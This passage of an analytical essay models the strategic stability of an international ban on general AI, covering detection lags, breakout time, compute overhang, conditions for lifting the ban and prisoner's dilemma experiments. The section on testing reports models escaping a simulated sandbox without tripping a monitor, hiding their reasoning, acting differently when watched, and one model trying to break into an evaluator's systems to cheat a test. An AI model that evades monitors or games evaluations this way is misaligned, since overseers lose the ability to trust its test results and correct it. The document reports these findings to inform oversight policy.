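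The cancellation holds only if someone will deploy at about that moment anyway, with the same chance of success. If going first means going sooner, with less safety research done, it adds to the danger, and that added danger doesn't cancel. But a power that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first. Tan calculates that going first is then worth an extra $D$ times the difference between the two powers' chances of alignment, so the more such a power fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to race.

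### A model with a detection lag

The next model uses invented numbers to illustrate how the added danger, the penalty for cheating and the detection lag work together. Two sides, A and B, are under a ban that lasts 120 months, and each expects the other to start developing general AI in month $t$. If A secretly starts $L$ months earlier, where $L$ is the detection lag, B notices in month $t$ and starts then, as it had planned, so A has a lead of $L$ months. Starting sooner would not lengthen the lead, because B would also notice and start sooner.

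Each month of lead is worth $v$. Cheating costs A a penalty $K$, such as sanctions. It also raises the probability of a catastrophe from $r(t)$ to $r(t-L)$, because less safety research has been done by then, and a catastrophe costs A an amount $D$. A therefore starts early if

$$vL > K + D\,[\,r(t-L) - r(t)\,].$$

Let $v = 2$, $K = 2$, $D = 1000$ and $r(t) = 0.2\,e^{-t/36}$. The risk is then 20 percent for a start on the day the ban begins and 0.7 percent for a start on the day it ends.

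If detection takes three months, starting in month 117 instead of month 120 gains A 6. The risk rises from 0.713 to 0.775 percent, a loss of 0.62, and the penalty brings the total loss to 2.62. So A starts in month 117. B can make the same calculation, so both sides expect a start in month 117, and each considers month 114. Every step back brings a slightly larger loss than the one before. Moving from month 54 to month 51 brings a loss of 5.88, still less than the gain of 6. Moving to month 48 would bring a loss of 6.22, so neither side does it, and the ban ends in month 51, almost six years early.

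If detection takes one month, starting early gains only 2. The penalty alone cancels that gain and the added risk subtracts another 0.20, so the ban lasts its full 120 months.

| Detection lag | Month in which both sides start |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 120 (the ban holds) |
| 2 months | 62 |
| 3 months | 51 |
| 6 months | 42 |
| 12 months | 36 |

A detection lag of three months is enough to cause most of the loss in the ban's length. If inspectors cut the lag from a year to six months, the ban would last only six months longer.

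The shared danger is a weak deterrent here because it grows in small steps. No government would jump straight from month 120 to month 51, since that would add 41.4 in expected harm, on top of the penalty, for a lead still worth only 6. But governments can get there in 23 steps, which add the same 41.4 in total. At each step, a government weighs only the harm that step adds, which is never more than 3.9. At the end, neither side has a lead, and both face a risk of 4.9 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

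With a three-month detection lag, a catastrophe would have to be about six and a half times as bad for danger alone to prevent the first step. Raising the penalty from 2 to 5.4 would also prevent it, as would detecting violations within about 34 days. A one-month lag is not always short enough, though. If a month of lead were worth 4 instead of 2, a ban with that lag would end in month 37.

The model also assumes that the parties reason many steps ahead. Like the proof for a known end, it needs another layer of "they know that we know" for every step. Two governments that think only three steps ahead would start in month 111, nine months early, which may be a tolerable loss for a ten-year ban.

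The detection lag plays a similar role in a more general model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that are already racing and must decide when to stop. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would wipe out both. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would want to stop even if its rival's technology stood still. If there is a lag, a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out. With a long enough lag, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. With a short lag, both firms always stop eventually, and their overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

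Faster detection can also do harm when the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. A firm is then tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop, and it loses little by waiting if detection is quick. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. An agreement to stop together then fails once the average detection lag drops below about 2.3 units of time, while stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag is below about 0.56. Stopping is permanent in their model, so it has no counterpart to a ban's end date, but the result suggests that better monitoring is not always an improvement.

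### Breakout time

Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Arms controllers use the term breakout time for how long a violator would need to get from what an agreement allows to the weapon it forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Governments could design a ban on general AI the same way, by limiting chips and existing models so that even a well-funded team would need a year or more to reach dangerous capabilities. Breakout time would be much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium, because AI that is halfway to the forbidden level can help with the remaining work, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the rest. Negotiators who want one year of warning might therefore have to aim for two or three.

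Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would catch a follower that cheated at the start before it reached that level, but would be too late if it began cheating a year into the pause.

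In Gan's example, monitoring is worth its cost until month 18.9 of a 36-month pause. Halving the cost extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. At these payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan says the payoffs are illustrative, so the exact months matter less than the finding that cheaper monitoring stays worthwhile for longer.

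The same model is somewhat reassuring about the last months of a ban. A leader is exposed to a secret project only until the leader responds or the ban ends. A follower that is six months behind and starts cheating three months before the end can't catch up before the leader is free to resume. Even if a follower cheated from the first day of the 36-month pause and met no response, the leader would still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower would pass the leader's old level during the pause, but the leader would restart on schedule and overtake it. Cheating benefits the follower in this model only if being ahead for a while is valuable in itself. Two equally capable powers have less protection, because any undetected start puts one of them ahead.

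Tan is more pessimistic about the end. Good monitoring reassures both sides while neither is close to deploying general AI. But if it later shows a lagging power that its rival is about to succeed, that power may deploy an unsafe system in self-defense.

### Preparing within the rules

Lawful preparation for the end of a ban carries no penalty and adds no accident risk while the ban lasts, so neither deterrent to a secret start in the detection-lag model applies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that developers who feel sure an agreement won't be renewed could spend the time before it expires preparing to expand. The parties might have to extend the limits to cover such preparation, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

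A company with an empty building, a power connection and a store of chips could begin large training runs months before a rival that had waited for the ban to lift. Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center would take 12 months, and that the fastest completed buildout of a frontier data center so far took about four months. For comparison, Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months.

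A company can prepare for the end of a ban by keeping its researchers together on permitted work in narrow AI or safety. Those researchers may think of better ways to train general AI and not publish them. Inspectors can count chips, but they would find it almost impossible to detect an idea that someone plans to try as soon as the ban ends.

Preparing to build general AI after the ban is different from secretly breaking the ban, but it makes breaking it easier. A data center full of chips that is legally serving customers could begin a forbidden training run as soon as its owner ordered it, so stockpiling chips shortens the time between deciding to break the ban and building general AI. A rival that sees the stockpile can't tell whether its owner plans to wait, so it will probably build one too. If the two stockpiles are the same size, neither side has gained a lead, but both can now build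 general AI faster.

### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could use as soon as a ban ended. Critics of pauses argue that if training stops but chip production continues, progress is only delayed and then comes in a jump.

The most detailed version of this debate is about Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that would delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). The group had considered a complete and permanent pause, but according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, it thinks such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. It also thinks that the longer the pause lasted, the greater the risk of a covert project succeeding. In Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and hold back software improvements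 while computing power keeps growing. AI matches top human experts by 2035, and both sides wait until 2040 to go further.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan builds up the computing power that would drive an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, though the plan is meant to prevent one. (Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, attributes the worry to Tom Davidson.) Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast as without the plan, and what might have taken a year would take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast,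 and the same progress would take perhaps a day.

Unused methods also accumulate during a ban. Under Plan A, companies must publish their research, and an international consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Publication prevents anyone from gaining a head start through secret ideas, but it also shows every potential defector which forbidden improvements it could use. As Forethought points out, a government that fears someone else will use them is tempted to do so first.

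One reply is that limits on computing power also slow the development of new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats new algorithms as the product of experiments that need computing power. If that is right, a ban on large experiments lets fewer untried ideas accumulate than simply extrapolating past progress suggests. This effect helps little under Plan A, where computing power keeps growing.

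Another reply is that the extra computing power can be used for safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that an AI company's computing power quadruples each year and that at full speed the company spends half of it on making models more capable. If the company waits a year, it can then follow its original path at the original speed with only an eighth of its computing power and use much of the rest for safety research. This works only if something stops the company from using all its computing power to go faster, as it would want to do in a race. Gan also assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how far capability advances and not on how quickly, whereas people who worry about overhang mostly fear the speed.

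The AI Futures Project proposes making the build-up reversible. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal breaks down, each side would use kill switches to destroy the computing power the other has added since signing. To make this possible, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other.

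Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centers. If the United States broke the deal, China could either race and keep its own data centers, or destroy the American ones and lose its own in return. If it chose to destroy them, China would lose a large part of its economy and fall further behind. Its computing power would drop from about half of America's to a tenth, because the chips that survive in storage would match the countries' shares from before the deal. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here stop China from punishing the violation. Even a few days' hesitation might be too long if the intelligence explosion takes a week.

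How much this matters depends on what would happen without a plan. If an unrestrained race is 99 percent likely to end in extinction, a faster explosion can add little to the risk. If the chance is 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the overhang could create the danger.

Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly, the reverse of Plan A. The drawbacks are that better software can leak to covert projects, and that the systems it produces may be harder to understand than large models that reason in readable text. But governments could lift a limit on chips more easily than they could undo a buildup, which would require demolishing expensive data centers and factories.

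## Bans that lift when alignment is solved

A ban that lifts when alignment is solved has no fixed final year from which backward induction could start. But like a ban with a set end date, it becomes harder to maintain as alignment research succeeds. Each government has a selfish reason to comply, even if inspections are poor, because it fears losing control of general AI. Progress on alignment removes that reason without reducing the benefit of building general AI first.

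One supporter of a ban conceded in an online debate that the usual temptations return once people know enough to build general AI safely. Ending a pause safely would then be a separate problem, even if the pause had solved most of the others.

### How much fear a ban needs

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out when fear alone is enough. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, a leader and a follower each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, meaning to halt for a time and put safety first. One of them wins in the end either way. Four quantities decide what they do:

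- The capability gap $\Delta$ is how far the leader is ahead, with 0 for equal powers.
- The winner's advantage $W$ runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss $1-W$, so at $W=1$ the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, $C$, falls on both sides. If $C$ is 5, losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, is how much room there is for the weaker side to win.

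A winner that paused is certain to keep control, while a winner that raced loses it with probability $r$, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15 percent. They cite surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction, and an older survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Median forecasts of extinction itself are nearer 5 percent. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent by judgment with these numbers in view and did not calculate it.

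If both sides do the same thing, the leader wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. A side that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by $e^{B}$, where $B = r/\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, $B$ is 1.5, and racing alone raises an equal power's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A state whose rival pauses does at least as well by pausing too if

$$r\,(C+1) \;\ge\; W\,(1-e^{-B})\,Q,$$

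where $Q$ is the rival's chance of winning when both pause. The left side is what a racing winner can expect to lose through an accident, including the win itself. The right side is what it gains by having raced. For equal powers with $W=1$, the two sides balance at $C = 1.59$. A state whose rival is already racing needs a stronger reason to pause, and there the threshold is 8.9.

These thresholds separate what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds. For equal powers, the only stable outcome when $C$ is below 1.59 is that both sides race (Preemption). Between 1.59 and 8.9, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, as in the assurance game (Trust). Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

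The fourth world, Subversion, needs a leader and a follower. With a gap of 0.2, the follower has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it races alone. When $C$ is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the follower races and the leader pauses, because the leader is likely to win anyway and doesn't want an accident.

A less hostile rivalry makes a ban easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the threshold for equal powers falls from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers it to 0.76, because cutting corners then improves the odds of winning by less.

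Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that the world may be closer to that point than people assume, because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing worry, but nobody has measured the $C$ on which any government acts. A person who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity may mean that a catastrophe would be terrible or that one is likely. Cost and likelihood are separate in the model, and they have to stay separate in the analysis of a conditional ban, because alignment research lowers the likelihood of a catastrophe but not its cost.

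### What happens as racing gets safer

States choose only once in the model, so nothing in it changes with time. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a dynamic version, states would pause until a little more safety was worth less to them than getting ahead of the rival, but they do not derive this. The calculation below is inferred from their formulas and is not one of their results. It sets $C$ at 5 and $W$ at 1, keeps the speed advantage of a lone racer at $B=1.5$, and lets research lower the risk of racing.

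| Risk of racing | Equal powers | One power ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | Both pausing is stable, and so is both racing | Both pause |
| 9 percent | Both pausing is stable, and so is both racing | The follower races, the leader pauses |
| 5 percent | Both race | Both race |

Two equal powers can sustain the ban until the risk falls to about 6.5 percent. Below that, each would race even if it were sure the other would pause. If the powers are unequal, the follower leaves when the risk is still about 11 percent, long before the leader wants to.

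The result depends on holding $B$ fixed. In the original formulas, a racer gains speed only by skipping precautions, so its speed advantage shrinks along with the risk. The threshold for equal powers then never rises above $C=4$, and two equal powers with $C=5$ could keep pausing no matter how safe racing became. The follower in the last column would still race once the risk fell below about 8 percent. For a ban, a fixed advantage seems more realistic, because a government that breaks it gets ahead mainly by working while its rival's laboratories are idle.

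In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model development over time. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. If the hazard of running ahead is low, the firms race and can't sustain an agreement to keep level with safety. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. In between, the firms may either race or keep level with safety. In one example, where safety advances at half of full speed, the boundaries are hazards of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

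Low danger therefore weakens restraint in this model too, but Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress helps. If safety advances at 90 percent of full speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that keep level with safety can use each advance as it arrives, so they give up little growth by not racing when safety advances quickly. Under a ban that holds capability still until the whole problem is solved, firms can't use these advances, so each one makes them appear to give up more by waiting. This is an argument for lifting a ban in steps.

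As the danger falls, restraint also survives only shorter periods of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide its newest model for a fixed time before rivals see it. With the numbers from their example, their formula gives the longest delay that restraint can survive as about 0.6 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, 0.2 at 0.7, and 0.04 at 0.55. So inspectors who were quick enough at the start of a ban may be too slow near its end, even if breakout time hasn't shrunk.

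Too much fear of a race can also undermine a ban. In one version of Gan's model of a 36-month pause, a race would bring an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research lowers this risk, and after about six months the threat becomes credible. The agreement then works only until month 10.4, when breakout time has become too short. If a race carries a 28 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only a few days. The payoffs are illustrative, but these results give reason to doubt that a more frightening technology is always easier to ban.

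One of Gan's results seems to show the opposite. If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the agreement in the main example lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. But the follower matches the leader's safety work only while both comply, and a country that cheats goes back to its own, weaker program, so the commitment makes cooperating safer without making racing safer. Joint monitoring and shared emergency procedures might have this effect in practice. A method for aligning AI would not, because a government that has learned the method can still use it after leaving the agreement. Whether safety work prolongs a ban therefore depends largely on how much of the added safety a country would keep after leaving.

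### A scramble after the solution and a scramble before it

If researchers have solved alignment, the risk of racing in Roussel and colleagues' model is zero. Two equal powers that race then have an expected payoff of 0.5 each, the same as if they paused. A late race would still decide who leads, but neither side need lose control of its AI. The ban would have served its purpose, even though the loser may fare very badly and a hurried race could lead to war or leave enormous power with a few people. The model does not include war or concentrated power.

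Powers are tempted to break the ban before alignment is solved. With $C=5$, equal powers start to race when the risk is still 6.5 percent, and each then has an expected payoff of 0.14 instead of 0.5. If they rate the catastrophe as worse, they race later, but they still race. With $C=50$, they wait until the risk is about 0.8 percent, which makes catastrophe much less likely. But by their own valuation they lose about as much as before, because they rate the catastrophe ten times as bad.

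The remaining risk also no longer falls as it did during the ban. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that when actors race, AI spends less time at each level of capability, so researchers make less safety progress before the next one. Much safety research is evaluating risks, forecasting and auditing models for hidden aims, and this work is far less useful if nobody can hold back after a bad result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would draw money away from safety, encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on the research they both need. If a race begins when the risk is 6.5 percent, the risk could easily rise above that.

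Two governments that foresee this would both prefer to wait a little longer, but below the threshold each does better by racing, whatever the other does. An agreement to wait would therefore need support from outside the model, such as punishment for a violation, and punishment depends on the detection lag.

### Private knowledge and pressure on the judges

Governments will act on their own estimates of the risk, and those estimates will differ. If the true risk is 10 percent but one government's scientists estimate it at 6 percent, that government will race to build general AI, so the most optimistic estimate tends to determine when the race begins. More time may not bring the estimates together. Critics of a pause argue that one expert can see evidence of alignment in the same results that another sees as evidence of well-hidden misalignment, so a longer pause would prolong the disagreement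 over whether it is working. That is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, since researchers do settle some questions, but nobody knows yet whether they can settle this one.

Some knowledge about safety will also be secret. Take two equal powers with $C=5$ again, and suppose that only power A finds a method that cuts the risk of racing from 15 percent to 2 percent. A's expected payoff is 0.72 if it keeps the method secret and races while B still pauses, 0.50 if it continues to comply, and 0.39 if it publishes the method, since both powers will then race at a 2 percent risk. A safety breakthrough therefore gives A a reason to cheat and to keep the breakthrough secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers let outside evaluators see their unreleased models, which would help with hidden capabilities, but evaluators would find it harder to tell that a research team has stopped worrying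 about the risk of racing.

A formal condition replaces these private guesses with a public decision, and Finke expects pressure on that decision from both directions. Companies with a stake in frontier AI would work hard to meet the condition, regardless of its purpose. If the condition is a test score, they will train for the test. Other actors may spend money to keep the ban in place after AI has become safe to develop. A power that expects to come second when development resumes has a motive to do this, and so does one whose industries do well under the ban.

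The rule for lifting the ban determines which kind of pressure works. If every great power must consent, as they must to change MIRI's draft treaty, any one of them can prolong the ban indefinitely by refusing to agree that alignment is solved. Its rival may then stop expecting the ban to be lifted and start preparing to withdraw. If a majority or a panel can lift the ban, the companies and governments that want to resume development need to persuade only a few people. Many of the people best qualified to sit on such a panel have worked for those companies or hope to.

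### Finke's four standards

Finke proposes four standards for a relaxation condition. It should be accurate, meaning that it reflects whether the risks have been dealt with, even when people try to manipulate it. It should be verifiable, so that everyone can tell when it is met. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving each state a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. It also helps if similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke graded seven types of condition as follows.

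| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for lifting | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
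| Condition to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The "preparedness" type of criterion would include alignment being solved, since it covers alignment research, safeguards against misuse, and society's ability to cope with effects such as mass unemployment. It is the only type with a high grade for accuracy, but one of three with a low grade for precedent. None of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements that Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the whole agreement.

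These grades are one researcher's judgments, and some look generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, yet says it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused a given harm. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Anyone who wanted the ban to continue could deliberately cause more. Even a record without incidents would prove little, because it would come from the weaker systems that the ban still permits.

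Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. States that are that afraid accept intrusive inspections and give up some freedom of action. But if their fear fades because alignment research is going well, they will presumably care less about accuracy and more about being free to leave, at about the time the judges have to decide.

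### Whether any present test would do

The parties could appoint a council of experts and ask it how likely AI is to cause human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the ban. That is the right question, but a government may weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the council, or be less cautious. Finke expects states to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to sign.

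Narrower questions are easier to answer, so the council could publish a list of technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe development. One candidate is proving that a system satisfies stated safety requirements, but Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as unattainable. Another is building an AI whose outputs researchers can explain completely from the concepts it computes with. Most researchers who study the inner workings of models pursue some version of that goal but have not agreed on a precise test for it.

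Attacks by paid testers produce a clear result, but not a lasting one. Finke describes a 2025 trial by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When an open challenge let anyone try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that made the first result its condition for lifting the ban would have lifted it for a system that was about to fail. Finke doesn't recommend any of these tests as sufficient.

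A test of behavior also assumes that observers can tell what a system is doing, and this is getting harder. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, drew on 25 expert interviews to warn that oversight could weaken (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). AISI had measurements by December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved".

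凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. It also describes an experiment in which researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

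The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and the researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The experiment measured what a model can do when told to, and provides little evidence of what it would try unprompted. But ability is a large part of the problem for any condition for lifting the ban. If a model can hide its reasoning and evade a monitor, a good test result may mean either that it is aligned or that it can tell when it is being tested. 凤凰网 also reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

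Models also cheat on tests without being told to. AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that had no honest solution because staff had set it up wrongly. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may miss some, and the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, according to its *Technical primer* (2026). A council that relied on test scores would therefore have to allow for undetected cheating.

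The ban would give researchers time to develop better tests, but they would have to develop them on permitted models, while the council would be deciding about stronger systems that nobody is yet allowed to build. Any decision to lift the ban would therefore rest partly on a prediction that methods which work on the weaker systems will also work on the stronger ones. Two governments could accept every test result and still disagree about that prediction, and the one with more to gain from resuming would have a strong incentive to believe it.

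## Experiments on cooperation with a known or unknown end

If people followed backward induction, nobody would cooperate in any round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Economists have tested this in laboratories for decades. Usually, students play in pairs for small sums of money over a fixed number of rounds, then start a new game with a different partner. Cooperating corresponds to complying with a ban, and defecting corresponds to racing.

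### How far cooperation unravels

Selten had not expected people to follow his own chain-store argument. He and Rolf Stoecker tested a similar one in *End behavior in sequences of finite prisoner's dilemma supergames* (1986), where participants played a series of ten-round games against changing opponents. Participants learned to cooperate early and defect near the end, and cooperation broke down earlier as they gained experience. Selten and Stoecker took this as a sign that people were learning backward induction. Later ten-round experiments found much the same pattern within a game. Friedman and Oprea write in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012) that most experienced players cooperate at first, but cooperation begins to unravel around round five and is rare after round eight.

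The effect of experience was less clear. In an experiment by Andreoni and Miller (1993), the first defection came later as people played more games, the opposite of what Selten and Stoecker had seen. To find out why, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed the raw data of five earlier experiments with 340 participants. They also ran a new experiment, in which students at New York University played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds.

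In these experiments, people learned two things that had opposite effects on when cooperation broke down. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate as long as their partner does, up to some chosen round, and defect from then on. In the earlier studies with eight or ten rounds, less than half of the play in the first game fitted such a strategy, but by the last game more than three quarters did in all but one version. This removes many early defections, so the average first defection comes later. But players also learn to defect just before they expect their partners to, which gradually moves the breakdown earlier. An experiment that stops after ten games may show mostly the first effect, while one that runs for thirty may show the second as well.

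The payoffs also matter a great deal. Embrey and colleagues calculate how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate until someone defects, as opposed to always defecting, before cooperation is worth trying. Let $g$ be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and $\ell$ the loss from cooperating with a defector, both measured in units of what the players gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In a game of $H$ rounds, the required confidence is

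$$\frac{\ell}{(H-1)+\ell-g}.$$

With the payoffs in the original table for the two powers, $g$ is 1 and $\ell$ is 0.5. A party then needs only 6 percent confidence in a ten-round ban, 20 percent in a four-round ban, and complete certainty in a two-round ban. (The 24 percent threshold calculated earlier for a ten-round ban was higher because it had to hold whatever a self-interested rival might do.)

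The new experiment had four versions. The table shows the required confidence in each and the share of players who cooperated from the sixteenth game onwards.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in round one | Cooperated in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds, mild temptation | 19 percent | 88 percent | 3 percent |
| Eight rounds, strong temptation | 41 percent | 57 percent | 4 percent |
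| Four rounds, mild temptation | 41 percent | 45 percent | 4 percent |
| Four rounds, strong temptation | 100 percent | 20 percent | 3 percent |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating in the two middle versions would require the same confidence in the other player, even though one version is twice as long. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. This is evidence against the common idea that people cooperate in long games because they can't think through so many steps. A longer game seems to help mainly because players have more rounds in which to gain from cooperating. If that holds for governments, lengthening a ban makes early compliance more likely only if both sides value the extra years.

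Hardly anyone cooperated in the last round of any version, but the breakdown spread to earlier rounds slowly. In the most cooperative version, the most common breaking point moved one round earlier for every ten games. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated a thousand games. At the end of the simulation, first-round cooperation in the most cooperative version was still above 80 percent, though slowly falling. In the other three versions, it soon dropped below 10 percent.

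In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays. The first defection moved earlier for about a week and then stabilized. Roughly 40 percent of the players were steady cooperators, who would not defect first even when this cost them money. They made it unprofitable for the others to keep defecting earlier. Embrey and colleagues had found only a limited effect when they removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, so the size of this minority probably matters.

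A government under a ban faces a single rival rather than a population of 94, so the share of steady cooperators becomes the chance that its rival will cooperate steadily. That chance is much like the small doubt that sustains cooperation in the model by Kreps and colleagues. Nobody knows whether it is close to 40 percent for a great power.

### A fixed end against a random one

None of these experiments compares a known end with an unknown one. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, did so with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some played games of exactly two or four rounds. For others, a participant rolled a four-sided die in public after every round to decide whether the game would go on. With a 50 percent chance of continuing, a game lasts two rounds on average, and with a 75 percent chance it lasts four, so the average lengths matched.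 Dal Bó left out the first three games of each kind, in which people were still learning, and found these rates of cooperation:

| Round | Exactly two rounds | 50 percent chance of continuing | Exactly four rounds | 75 percent chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 percent | 31 percent | 35 percent | 46 percent |
| 2 | 7 percent | 26 percent | 22 percent | 41 percent |
| 3 | – | 20 percent | 19 percent | 39 percent |
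| 4 | – | 13 percent | 11 percent | 35 percent |

In the last round of games fixed at four rounds, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games, where the rate was around 10 percent. They also cooperated less in round one than when the end was random, so they seem to have anticipated the end. The gap widened with experience, as cooperation in the four-round games fell from 32 percent in the first game to 21 percent in the tenth, with no such decline in randomly ended games of the same average length.

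A random end did not help cooperation much when the temptation to defect was too strong relative to the chance of continuing. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. At a 50 percent chance of continuing, theory allows lasting mutual cooperation under only one of them. Both players cooperated 19 percent of the time under that set and 3 percent under the other.

Games of two or four rounds are never far from their end, which may exaggerate the difference. In *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment* (2012), Normann and Wallace had people play 22 rounds before the different stopping rules came into effect. They found no significant difference in cooperation between games with a known end, a random end and an end players knew nothing about. A known end may therefore do little to reduce cooperation while it is still far off.

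### When players can react at once

In all these experiments, a defector gains for a whole round before the partner can respond. Friedman and Oprea removed most of that delay. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 60-second games with a clock showing the time left, and earned money continuously. They could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and each saw the other's switch almost instantly. Once the students had some experience, the median pair spent 89 percent of the time in mutual cooperation. When Friedman and Oprea divided the same 60 seconds into eight rounds, the median fell to 25 percent, and when each student could choose only once, it was zero.

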